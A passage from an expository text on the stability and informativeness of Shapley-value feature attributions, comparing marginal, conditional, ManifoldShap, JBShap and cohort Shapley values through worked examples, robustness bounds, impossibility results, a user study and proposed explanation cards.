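| $(-0.01, 1)$ | −0.8 | −0.4 and 1.4 | 0 and 1 |

The input moves by 0.02 and the prediction is 1 in both rows, but the conditional credit for age changes sign. The sign would still change if the two inputs were closer together, as long as they stayed on opposite sides of zero.

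The jump comes from the change in the conditional distribution of $X_2$ across the threshold, which is 0.8 in total variation distance. Impossible records don't cause it, since both inputs lie in the support and one person in twenty has a negative $x_1$ together with $x_2 = 1$. With $L = 1$ and $B = 1$, the proof's intermediate bound on the change in the expected output given $x_1$ is 1.62, and the actual change is 1.6. So the extra term for conditional values can be almost exactly right, even though it was far too large for the normal features.

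Whether the jump in the conditional credits at the pension age is a fault depends on what they are used for. If all we know about a person is their age, we should expect them to have a pension if they are just over the pension age but not if they are just under it, and the conditional credits correctly reflect this difference. But they would be a poor basis for explaining to two applicants born a week apart why the model gave them the same score.

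*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about SHAP with conditional averages. It finds that the change in the explanation can be bounded in proportion to the change in the input only if the model is smooth and the conditional average is stable. Discrete values, truncation or rounding in the data can make the average jump and rule out any such bound. The paper doesn't give a value for the constant, so it clarifies when a bound can exist but doesn't tighten the one from 2023.

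Marginal explanations can also jump if the model does. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, and the model outputs 1 only when both are positive. At $(0.01,-1)$ the credits for $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 0.125 and −0.375. At $(-0.01,-1)$ they are both −0.125. The prediction is 0 at each input, but the marginal rule also evaluates the model at records with a positive $x_2$, where moving $x_1$ across zero changes the output. Random forests and boosted trees have many such thresholds, so the guarantee for marginal values doesn't cover some of the models that people most often explain with SHAP.

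### Regions and cohorts

Taufiq and colleagues prove robustness results for ManifoldShap under changes to the model. Lin and colleagues' proof suggests what happens when the input changes, but the following is an inference from that proof, and neither paper states it as a theorem.

ManifoldShap draws the unknown features from a distribution $Q$ and keeps the values that leave the record inside the region $Z$. Suppose that $Q$ does not depend on the known values, as when the interventional rule equals the marginal one. Let $A$ be the set of values it keeps for the first input and $A'$ the set it keeps for the second. The total variation distance between the two restricted distributions is then exactly

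$$1-\frac{Q(A\cap A')}{\max\{Q(A),\,Q(A')\}}.$$

The value function changes by at most $L\|x_S-x'_S\|$ plus $2B$ times this quantity. The second term is small if the method keeps nearly the same values for both inputs. It can be large if the edge of $Z$ moves abruptly, or if the method keeps so few values that a small movement of the edge replaces a large share of them.

Where the region has an abrupt edge, a small change in the input can flip the signs of the ManifoldShap credits. Suppose the data are spread evenly over two adjoining rectangles, one with $x_1$ between 0 and 1 and $x_2$ between −0.2 and 1, the other with $x_1$ between −1 and 0 and $x_2$ between −1 and 0.2. Let $Z$ be the two rectangles together and let $f = x_2$. Moving from $(0.01,0)$ to $(-0.01,0)$ changes the ManifoldShap credits for $x_1$ and $x_2$ from 0.15 and −0.15 to −0.15 and 0.15. The conditional credits change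 from 0.2 and −0.2 to −0.2 and 0.2, while the marginal credits stay at zero. A classifier made of decision trees would naturally produce a region with steps like these.

When the region is smooth, how fast the credit changes depends on how unusual the case is. In the earlier example of $f = x_1$, with a correlation of 0.85 and the ellipse that holds 99.9% of the data, the ManifoldShap credit of $x_2$ rises by about 0.15 per unit as $x_2$ goes from 0.5 to 1, and by about 0.51 as it goes from 2 to 3. The conditional credit rises by 0.425 per unit throughout. ManifoldShap is thus steadier than the conditional rule for ordinary cases and less steady for unusual ones, where it discards most of its draws.

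JBShap's stability depends on how smooth the data density $p$ is, because it explains the product $f \cdot p$ rather than the model $f$ alone. Suppose $f$ has Lipschitz constant $L$ and absolute value at most $B$, and $p$ has Lipschitz constant $K$ and never exceeds $P$. Then JBShap's value function changes at a rate of at most $LP+BK$. This bound doesn't apply to a density with a sharp edge, because no finite $K$ exists.

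Cohort Shapley values jump whenever a recorded case crosses a similarity cutoff. In the earlier example of six flats, flat A measured 50 m² and flat B 55 m², a difference just within the cutoff of 5 m². If a surveyor remeasured A at 49.9 m², B would drop out of A's size cohort. The credit for size would change from −125 to about −151, although the predicted rent would fall by only 1.

### Experiments with changed inputs

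Lin and colleagues first tested their bounds on a logistic regression with four normally distributed features. The true coefficients were 5, 0, 3 and 1, and the correlation between the first two features was adjustable. They explained 50 test cases, moved each one in 50 random directions at each of 50 distances up to 2, and recorded the largest change in the explanation at each distance.

All the changes stayed below the theoretical limits. Multiplying the fitted coefficients by factors from 0.05 to 2 changed the measured rate in proportion, as the bound predicts. Conditional explanations became less stable as the correlation between the first two features rose from 0 to 1, and at perfect correlation they changed faster than marginal ones.

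The bounds were well above the measured changes. With the true coefficients, $L$ is about 1.48, so even the marginal bound allows an explanation to move by 5.9 when the input moves by 1, which is farther than credits for a probability can move. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are conservative and suggest replacing the global constants with local ones. The test at a correlation of 1 compares a real case with one that cannot occur, because the first two values are always equal in the data but a random movement almost always makes them differ.

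In practice, the theory suggests training smoother models. Weight decay, a standard training penalty on large weights, tends to lower a neural network's Lipschitz constant. Lin and colleagues trained networks with different amounts of weight decay to predict whether a white wine has a quality rating above 6, using 11 chemical measurements of 4,898 wines. With so few features, they could evaluate all 2,048 coalitions.

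More weight decay made the explanations more stable under the baseline, marginal and conditional rules, at every size of input change tested. The networks' accuracy hardly varied. A flatter model also has smaller credits, which would shrink the differences between explanations even if the pattern of credits were no steadier. But the results were similar for correlations between explanations, which don't depend on the overall size of the credits.

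Tests on three image collections showed the same trend under the baseline rule. On Imagenette, which contains ten of ImageNet's categories, large amounts of weight decay increased stability but reduced accuracy.

Random sampling also makes explanations unstable. If a program draws new background rows for each explanation, two runs on the same case will differ. For a classifier's probabilities, a standard inequality shows that about 740 independent draws are enough to put one coalition's average within 0.05 of its true value 95% of the time. The paper's formula gives about 2,950 because it allows outputs from −1 to 1. In the synthetic test, sampling error tended to be smaller under the conditional rule, probably because the known values narrow the range of the unknown ones. Under the marginal rule, using the same background rows for both inputs in a comparison makes the estimated averages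 satisfy the Lipschitz bound too.

### The bounds for a changed model

Now keep the input fixed and replace model $f_1$ with $f_2$. Let $R$ be any set of inputs on which the two differ by at most $\delta$, and let $\rho$ be the share of filled-in records that land in $R$. Lin and colleagues show that

$$|v_1(S)-v_2(S)| \le \delta\rho + 2B(1-\rho).$$

Records inside $R$ contribute a difference of at most $\delta$, and the rest contribute at most $2B$, the largest possible difference between two outputs of size $B$.

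The conditional rule uses only records in the support. If $R$ is the support, then $\rho = 1$ and the value function changes by at most the largest difference between the two models on the support. The marginal rule can also use records outside the support, so in general its bound is the largest difference between the models anywhere. Under either rule, the distance between the two explanations is at most $2\sqrt d$ times the corresponding largest difference. If the input also changes, the distance is at most the sum of the bounds for the two changes.

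To test stability, the researchers compared two logistic regressions with coefficients $(5,0,3,1)$ and $(0,5,3,1)$. When the first two features were identical, the models made the same predictions on every input that could occur. Their conditional explanations were then nearly the same, but their marginal explanations could differ a lot. The gap between the conditional and marginal rules narrowed as the correlation between the two features fell.

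This follows from the models' linear scores. When the first two features both equal 1, switching models changes the marginal credit of each by 5. It changes the conditional credit of each by $5(1-r)$, where $r$ is their correlation. This change is 0 at a correlation of 1, 0.05 at 0.99 and 0.75 at 0.85.

The theorem does not capture this gradual change. At a correlation of 1, the support contains only inputs with $x_1 = x_2$, and the bound is zero. At 0.99, the support is the whole space, including inputs such as $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = -3$, where one model gives a probability near 1 and the other a probability near 0. The largest difference between the models on the support is almost 1, so the bound becomes useless, although the explanations have barely changed.

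Lin and colleagues also checked that large changes to a model alter its explanations, by replacing the weights of trained networks with random ones, layer by layer. For the wine network, the correlation between the old and new Shapley explanations fell to about zero, while for integrated gradients, a method based on the model's slopes, it stayed around 0.5. The theorem couldn't have guaranteed this, because an explanation that never changed would satisfy any upper bound on the amount of change.

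### Changes where data are rare

The claim that conditional values resist changes to the model is compatible with Yeh and colleagues' proof that they are not strongly T-robust, because the two results measure the change in the model differently. Yeh and colleagues weight the difference by the density, so the jump of 1,000 near $x_2 = 5$ in their counterexample is tiny by their measure. Lin and colleagues use the largest difference on the support. The features are normal and the support is the whole plane, so that difference is 1,000, and their theorem allows the conditional average to change by that much.

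Changes outside the support cannot affect conditional values. Changes in a sparse part of it can, if the known values lead the calculation there. How much they matter depends on the case, and the share $\rho$ makes it possible to work this out. Take two standard normal features with a correlation of 0.85, and two classifiers that agree throughout the ellipse holding 99.9% of the data. Since probabilities differ by at most 1, the average output when only $x_2$ is known can change by at most the share of filled-in records outside the ellipse:

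| Value of $x_2$ | Marginal records outside | Conditional records outside |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 0.03% |
| 2 | 52% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 92% | 3% |
| 3.5 | 99% | 21% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |

For most people, such a change barely affects conditional Shapley values. For someone with an extreme feature value, these Shapley values offer little or no protection, because every record that shares that feature value is rare.

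Each method is therefore stable under a different condition on the two models:

| Where the models must be close | Method with a guarantee |
|---|---|
| At every input | Marginal |
| Throughout the support | Conditional |
| Inside the region $Z$ | ManifoldShap |
| Everywhere, after multiplying by the density | JBShap |
| At the recorded cases | Cohort Shapley |

Yeh and colleagues found that conditional credit for sex fell by more than half in their census test, but this doesn't contradict the theorem either. On test records, their altered network's predicted probabilities differed from the original's by an average of 0.01 where the two networks predicted the same class and 0.07 where they didn't. The conditional credits could therefore have changed somewhat even if they were estimated without error.

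Lin and colleagues suggest that explanations should survive small modifications to a model, such as quantization, which stores its weights with fewer digits, or accurate distillation, which trains a second model to imitate it. An engineer may be able to calculate a limit on how much quantization changes the model's output at every input in a given range, and the marginal guarantee then applies in that range. People normally compare a distilled model with the original only on test cases, and even if the two agree perfectly on those, the largest difference elsewhere in the support is unknown.

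## What a reader can infer about the model

An applicant who learns that her income lowered her credit score by 0.2 may also want to know how the bank scores people like her, or what would happen if she earned more. A stable Shapley credit doesn't necessarily help with either question. We can work out what it does tell her by asking which models it rules out. Before she sees the explanation, the bank could be using any model that gives her this score. Afterwards, only the models that also give her these Shapley credits remain possible.

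Restricting the calculation to the region where the data lie doesn't guarantee that this list gets usefully shorter. It also means that a reader can't learn from the explanation how the model behaves at impossible inputs.

### What counts as informative

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* turns this idea into a definition. It begins with a class of models that the reader considers possible, such as all decision trees. Let $F_{\text{predict}}$ be the models in the class that give the explained case $x_0$ its actual prediction, and let $F_{\text{explain}}$ be the models in $F_{\text{predict}}$ that also give $x_0$ its actual explanation. The explanation is informative if, when $n$ cases are drawn at random from the data, there is a positive probability that some model in $F_{\text{predict}}$ makes predictions on them that no model in $F_{\text{explain}}$ can match.

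An explanation passes this test even if it rules out only one odd pattern of predictions on a sample that almost never occurs, so failing is much more informative than passing.

For SHAP, the paper starts with models that are constant on each cell of a grid. If the data have positive density everywhere, a large enough sample can put a case in every cell. The predictions on that sample then determine the whole model, including its marginal Shapley values. A model with different Shapley values therefore makes predictions that no model in $F_{\text{explain}}$ can match, so the explanation is informative.

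Now return to data spread evenly along the diagonal of a square, where the two features are always equal. If $m$ is the model's average prediction, the marginal credits satisfy

$$\phi_1+\phi_2 = f(x_0)-m, \qquad \phi_1-\phi_2 = v(\{1\})-v(\{2\}).$$

A reader who already knows the prediction can work out the average from the sum of the two attributions. The cell that contains $x_0$ contributes equally to $v(\{1\})$ and $v(\{2\})$ and cancels out, so the difference between the attributions depends only on cells off the diagonal. No real case falls in those cells, so a reader can't infer anything about real predictions from the split between the two features. The paper's result assumes that every model in the class has an average of zero. The reader then already knows the average, so the sum adds nothing either, and marginal SHAP is completely uninformative.

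The paper doesn't analyse conditional values, but its definition is easy to apply to them. Each feature determines the other, so $v(\{1\}) = v(\{2\}) = f(x_0)$ and each gets $(f(x_0)-m)/2$. A reader who knows the prediction and the average can work out both credits without an explanation, so conditional values are uninformative on the diagonal too. Changing the model off the diagonal doesn't affect them, but only because they depend solely on the prediction and the average.

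### Models that can change abruptly

Even when the data fill the space, marginal SHAP is uninformative about decision trees of unlimited depth. The marginal credits at $x_0$ depend on the model's average output and on its outputs at inputs that share at least one exact feature value with $x_0$. If the features are continuous, a random case almost never shares one. A deep enough tree can therefore put each sampled case in its own tiny box and give it any output. It then adjusts one more box to restore the average, and the credits at $x_0$ stay the same. (There is an exception when the average is at the very end of the allowed range, because then almost every output must be there too.)

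The same construction works for conditional values, because a conditional average for the coalition $S$ also uses only inputs that share the values in $S$ with $x_0$. Conditioning removes impossible inputs from the calculation, but the model can still change abruptly next to the possible ones.

The result holds even for additive models, which are sums of functions of one feature each. In these models, a feature's marginal credit is simply its own contribution minus its average contribution. But if that contribution can jump anywhere, we can infer nothing about its value at an income of 50,001 dollars from its value at 50,000. Explaining more cases doesn't help, since the result holds for any finite number of explanations.

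Limiting a tree's depth makes marginal SHAP informative because a tree of depth $K$ has at most $2^K$ leaves. These are too few to rearrange the tree around a large sample and still keep one leaf for correcting the average.

These worst-case results concern what a reader can rule out with certainty, and trained trees rarely have a special box around every case. Many explanations together might still make some models much less likely, a possibility the paper leaves to future work. But the reader would then be relying on an assumption about how trained models behave, and the explanations can't confirm that assumption.

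### Credits and small changes to one feature

Raising a feature that has a positive credit can raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged, though people often read the credit as a sign that the output would rise. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for methods that are complete and linear, which include marginal SHAP. A method is complete if its credits add up to the prediction minus the average prediction, and linear if each feature's credit in an additive model depends only on that feature's own function.

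The theorem guarantees that any model behaviour near a feature's current value can occur with any credit for that feature. It requires only that the model class include simple piecewise-linear functions and that some of the comparison data lie outside that neighbourhood.

For example, suppose a feature is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and we explain a case where it equals 0.5. Between 0.4 and 0.6, one model is flat at 0, a second rises as $x-0.5$, and a third falls as $0.5-x$. Below 0.4, each model keeps the value it has at 0.4. Above 0.6, each falls with a slope of −12.5. All three models output 0 at the case and have an average of −1, so the feature gets a credit of 1 in each. Someone who wants a slightly higher output would need to raise the feature under the second model and lower it under the third, while a small change does nothing under the first.

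No rule based on the credits can tell such models apart better than guessing. If a rule labels every rising model as rising with a probability of at least 0.8, it also labels some falling model as rising with a probability of at least 0.8.

In this example, the three models' misleading credits come from their behaviour between 0.6 and 1, where 40% of the real cases lie, and not from impossible inputs. When features depend on one another, the models in the general proof also differ outside the support. The paper does not settle whether the theorem still holds if the models must agree there.

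Bilodeau and colleagues also leave conditional values to future work, although they expect a similar result. With independent features, the conditional and marginal rules coincide, so the theorem already applies. With dependent features, the same construction can still give any single feature any amount of credit. If the model uses only that feature, making the model's outer slope steeper moves the overall average, and the other conditional averages move in the same direction or not at all. It is harder to determine whether two models with different local behaviour can share a whole list of credits, because conditional values also give credit to features the model does not use.

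The theorem wouldn't apply if the case were compared only with close neighbours, because it requires some comparison data farther away. But that comparison might still not answer the reader's question. If the comparison values are spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6, the feature gets a credit of zero in all three example models.

Bilodeau and colleagues checked whether trained neural networks show the same problem, using five tabular datasets and three image collections. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded whether the model's average output was higher when the feature was above its current value or below it. They tried to predict this from the feature's credit. Predictions from marginal SHAP were about as accurate as guessing in almost all the experiments. Predictions from the model's gradient, its slope at the case, were sometimes much better on tabular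 data, but every method was near guessing on images.

A Shapley value measures distance from an average and was never meant to measure a slope, but people use it as if it did. The paper cites a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival.

Running the model at nearby values is a more direct way to find out whether its output changes with a feature. If the output can't change faster than the feature does, five evenly spaced runs are enough to detect any change of 0.01 in the output as the feature rises by 0.05. Combinations of features require many more runs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculated that finding such a change among ten features at once takes roughly 20,000 runs for a success rate above 90%.

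### Changing one feature alone

Changing one feature while holding the others fixed may produce an impossible input. With the two binary features that are always equal, the models $f = x_1$ and $f = x_2$ both output 0 at $(0,0)$ and 1 at $(1,1)$. Changing only $x_1$ from 1 to 0 at $(1,1)$ gives the impossible input $(0,1)$, where the first model outputs 0 and the second still outputs 1.

A method that uses only the outputs at $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ gets the same numbers from both models, so it must give both the same explanation. A reader can't infer from that explanation what changing $x_1$ alone would do. This applies to exact conditional values, cohort Shapley, JBShap with the exact density, and ManifoldShap with those two inputs as its region.

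Marginal values do depend on the outputs at the impossible inputs, but a reader can recover only the difference between those outputs. If the model outputs $a$ at $(1,0)$ and $b$ at $(0,1)$, the difference between the two credits is $(a-b)/2$. A model that outputs 1 only when both features are 1 has $a=b=0$, and a model that outputs 1 when either is 1 has $a=b=1$. Both models give each feature 1/4 at $(1,1)$, but setting $x_1$ to 0 there changes the output to 0 in the first model and leaves it at 1 in the second. Anyone with access to the model can find $a$ and $b$ by running it at $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$.

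Whether the answer matters depends on the features. Nobody can change a person's age in years without also changing their age in months. But if the features are two fields on a form that honest applicants always fill in the same way, a fraudster might well enter different values, and the bank would want to know how its model responds.

### Clarity, confidence and accuracy

A reader may also find an explanation clear without learning anything from it. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) tested this with 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, who together made 3,735 case reviews. The cases came from five datasets on maternal health, consumer credit, home-equity loans, income and card fraud. For each case, participants saw the model's risk score and, except in a control condition, a bar chart of the four largest Shapley values with short written reasons. They decided whether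 the case was a risk, said how confident they were and rated the explanation as clear or confusing.

The study compared eight ways of filling in unknown features, all with the same screen layout, and the table shows four of them. An odds ratio above 1 means better odds of a clear rating, higher confidence or a correct decision. The baseline is the average explanation for clarity and no explanation for confidence and correct decisions. The ± figures are standard errors.

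| How unknown features get their values | Clarity | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Together, from the same row (marginal) | 1.18 ± 0.14 | 1.11 ± 0.14 | 0.76 ± 0.14 |
| Separately, each from its own distribution | 1.52 ± 0.19 | 1.20 ± 0.16 | 1.19 ± 0.23 |
| From cases similar on the known features (conditional) | 1.23 ± 0.14 | 1.58 ± 0.20 | 0.99 ± 0.19 |
| All set to zero | 0.57 ± 0.06 | 1.20 ± 0.15 | 1.04 ± 0.20 |

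Drawing each feature separately got the best clarity rating of the eight. It was significantly clearer than the average explanation, but its lead over the marginal and conditional versions could be due to chance. The study therefore doesn't show that ignoring the dependence between features makes explanations easier to understand.

None of the eight versions detectably improved accuracy, but the estimates are rough. For separate draws, the 95% interval runs from about 0.8 to 1.7, which is consistent with either a useful improvement or some harm. Conditional explanations clearly made participants more confident, but there was no sign that they made better decisions. The researchers see a risk of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output too readily.

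The conditional explanations were also less accurate. The researchers trained networks to predict Shapley values within milliseconds. The network for conditional values picked the same top feature as a slower calculation in only 63% of cases, against 80% for marginal values. The researchers left out ManifoldShap and other methods that generate realistic records because they considered them too slow for this setting, so the study offers no evidence on how people respond to those methods.

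It also did not test what participants had learned about the model. Deciding whether a transaction is fraudulent differs from predicting how the model would score a slightly altered transaction. An experiment in which participants made such predictions would better test the explanations in this section.

### What an explanation should disclose

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) suggests giving readers the missing information along with the credits. In its example, a doctor uses a model that predicts heart disease, and the prediction for a 43-year-old patient comes with a marginal Shapley value of −0.22 for age. The doctor might assume that similar patients have similar Shapley values, or that the predicted risk would be higher if this patient were older, but neither has to be true.

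In one example, the credit for age rises with age among similar patients while the predicted risk falls. This can happen because a change in age also changes the credits of other features, such as chest pain during exercise. A plot of the credit for age against age leaves out those changes.

The proposed card first defines a local region, a box around the patient's 50 nearest neighbours in the data. It plots the credit for age of each patient in that box and draws a curve through the points. The program also varies each patient's age, holds everything else fixed and records how the prediction changes. Two dotted lines mark the largest and smallest changes. The doctor can use the plot to estimate the effect of a different age if the lines are close together and follow the curve, but the card carries a warning against this if they are far apart.

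An explanation is informative in the formal sense if it also shows how much the credits vary nearby and they vary little enough. The credits add up to the prediction minus a fixed average, so if each of ten credits stays within 0.01 of its value throughout a region, the prediction stays within 0.1 of its value there. The same reasoning works for conditional values, and for ManifoldShap inside its region, but not for JBShap, whose credits add up to a change in the product of output and density.

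The dotted lines show the effect of changing one feature alone, which a method restricted to the data may be unable to show. But the program gets them by running the model on altered patient records, some of which may be unrealistic, so a card could also report how many of those records fall in regions where data are rare.

Günther and colleagues argue that such cards could help companies comply with the European Union's AI Act. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to give the organizations that use them enough information to interpret the output. This requirement applies to many of these systems from December 2027.

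Their SHAP card uses marginal values throughout. When several value functions are in use, a card also needs to identify the one behind each number, because the same number supports different conclusions under different functions. An exact, nonzero marginal credit proves that the model uses the feature, though perhaps only on impossible inputs. A nonzero conditional credit proves only that learning the feature's value changes the expected output for at least one set of known features. Under ManifoldShap, a nonzero credit can mean that the model uses the feature inside the region, or only that the feature helps determine which records fall there.

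A reader of a ManifoldShap explanation therefore needs to know how the analyst drew the region, what share of real cases it holds and how many spliced records the program discarded for the case being explained. In the earlier example of $f = x_1$ with a correlation of 0.85, the program discards 52% of the spliced records when only $x_2 = 2$ is fixed. A reader who saw that figure would know that $x_2$ may get its credit from the shape of the region, as it does in that example.
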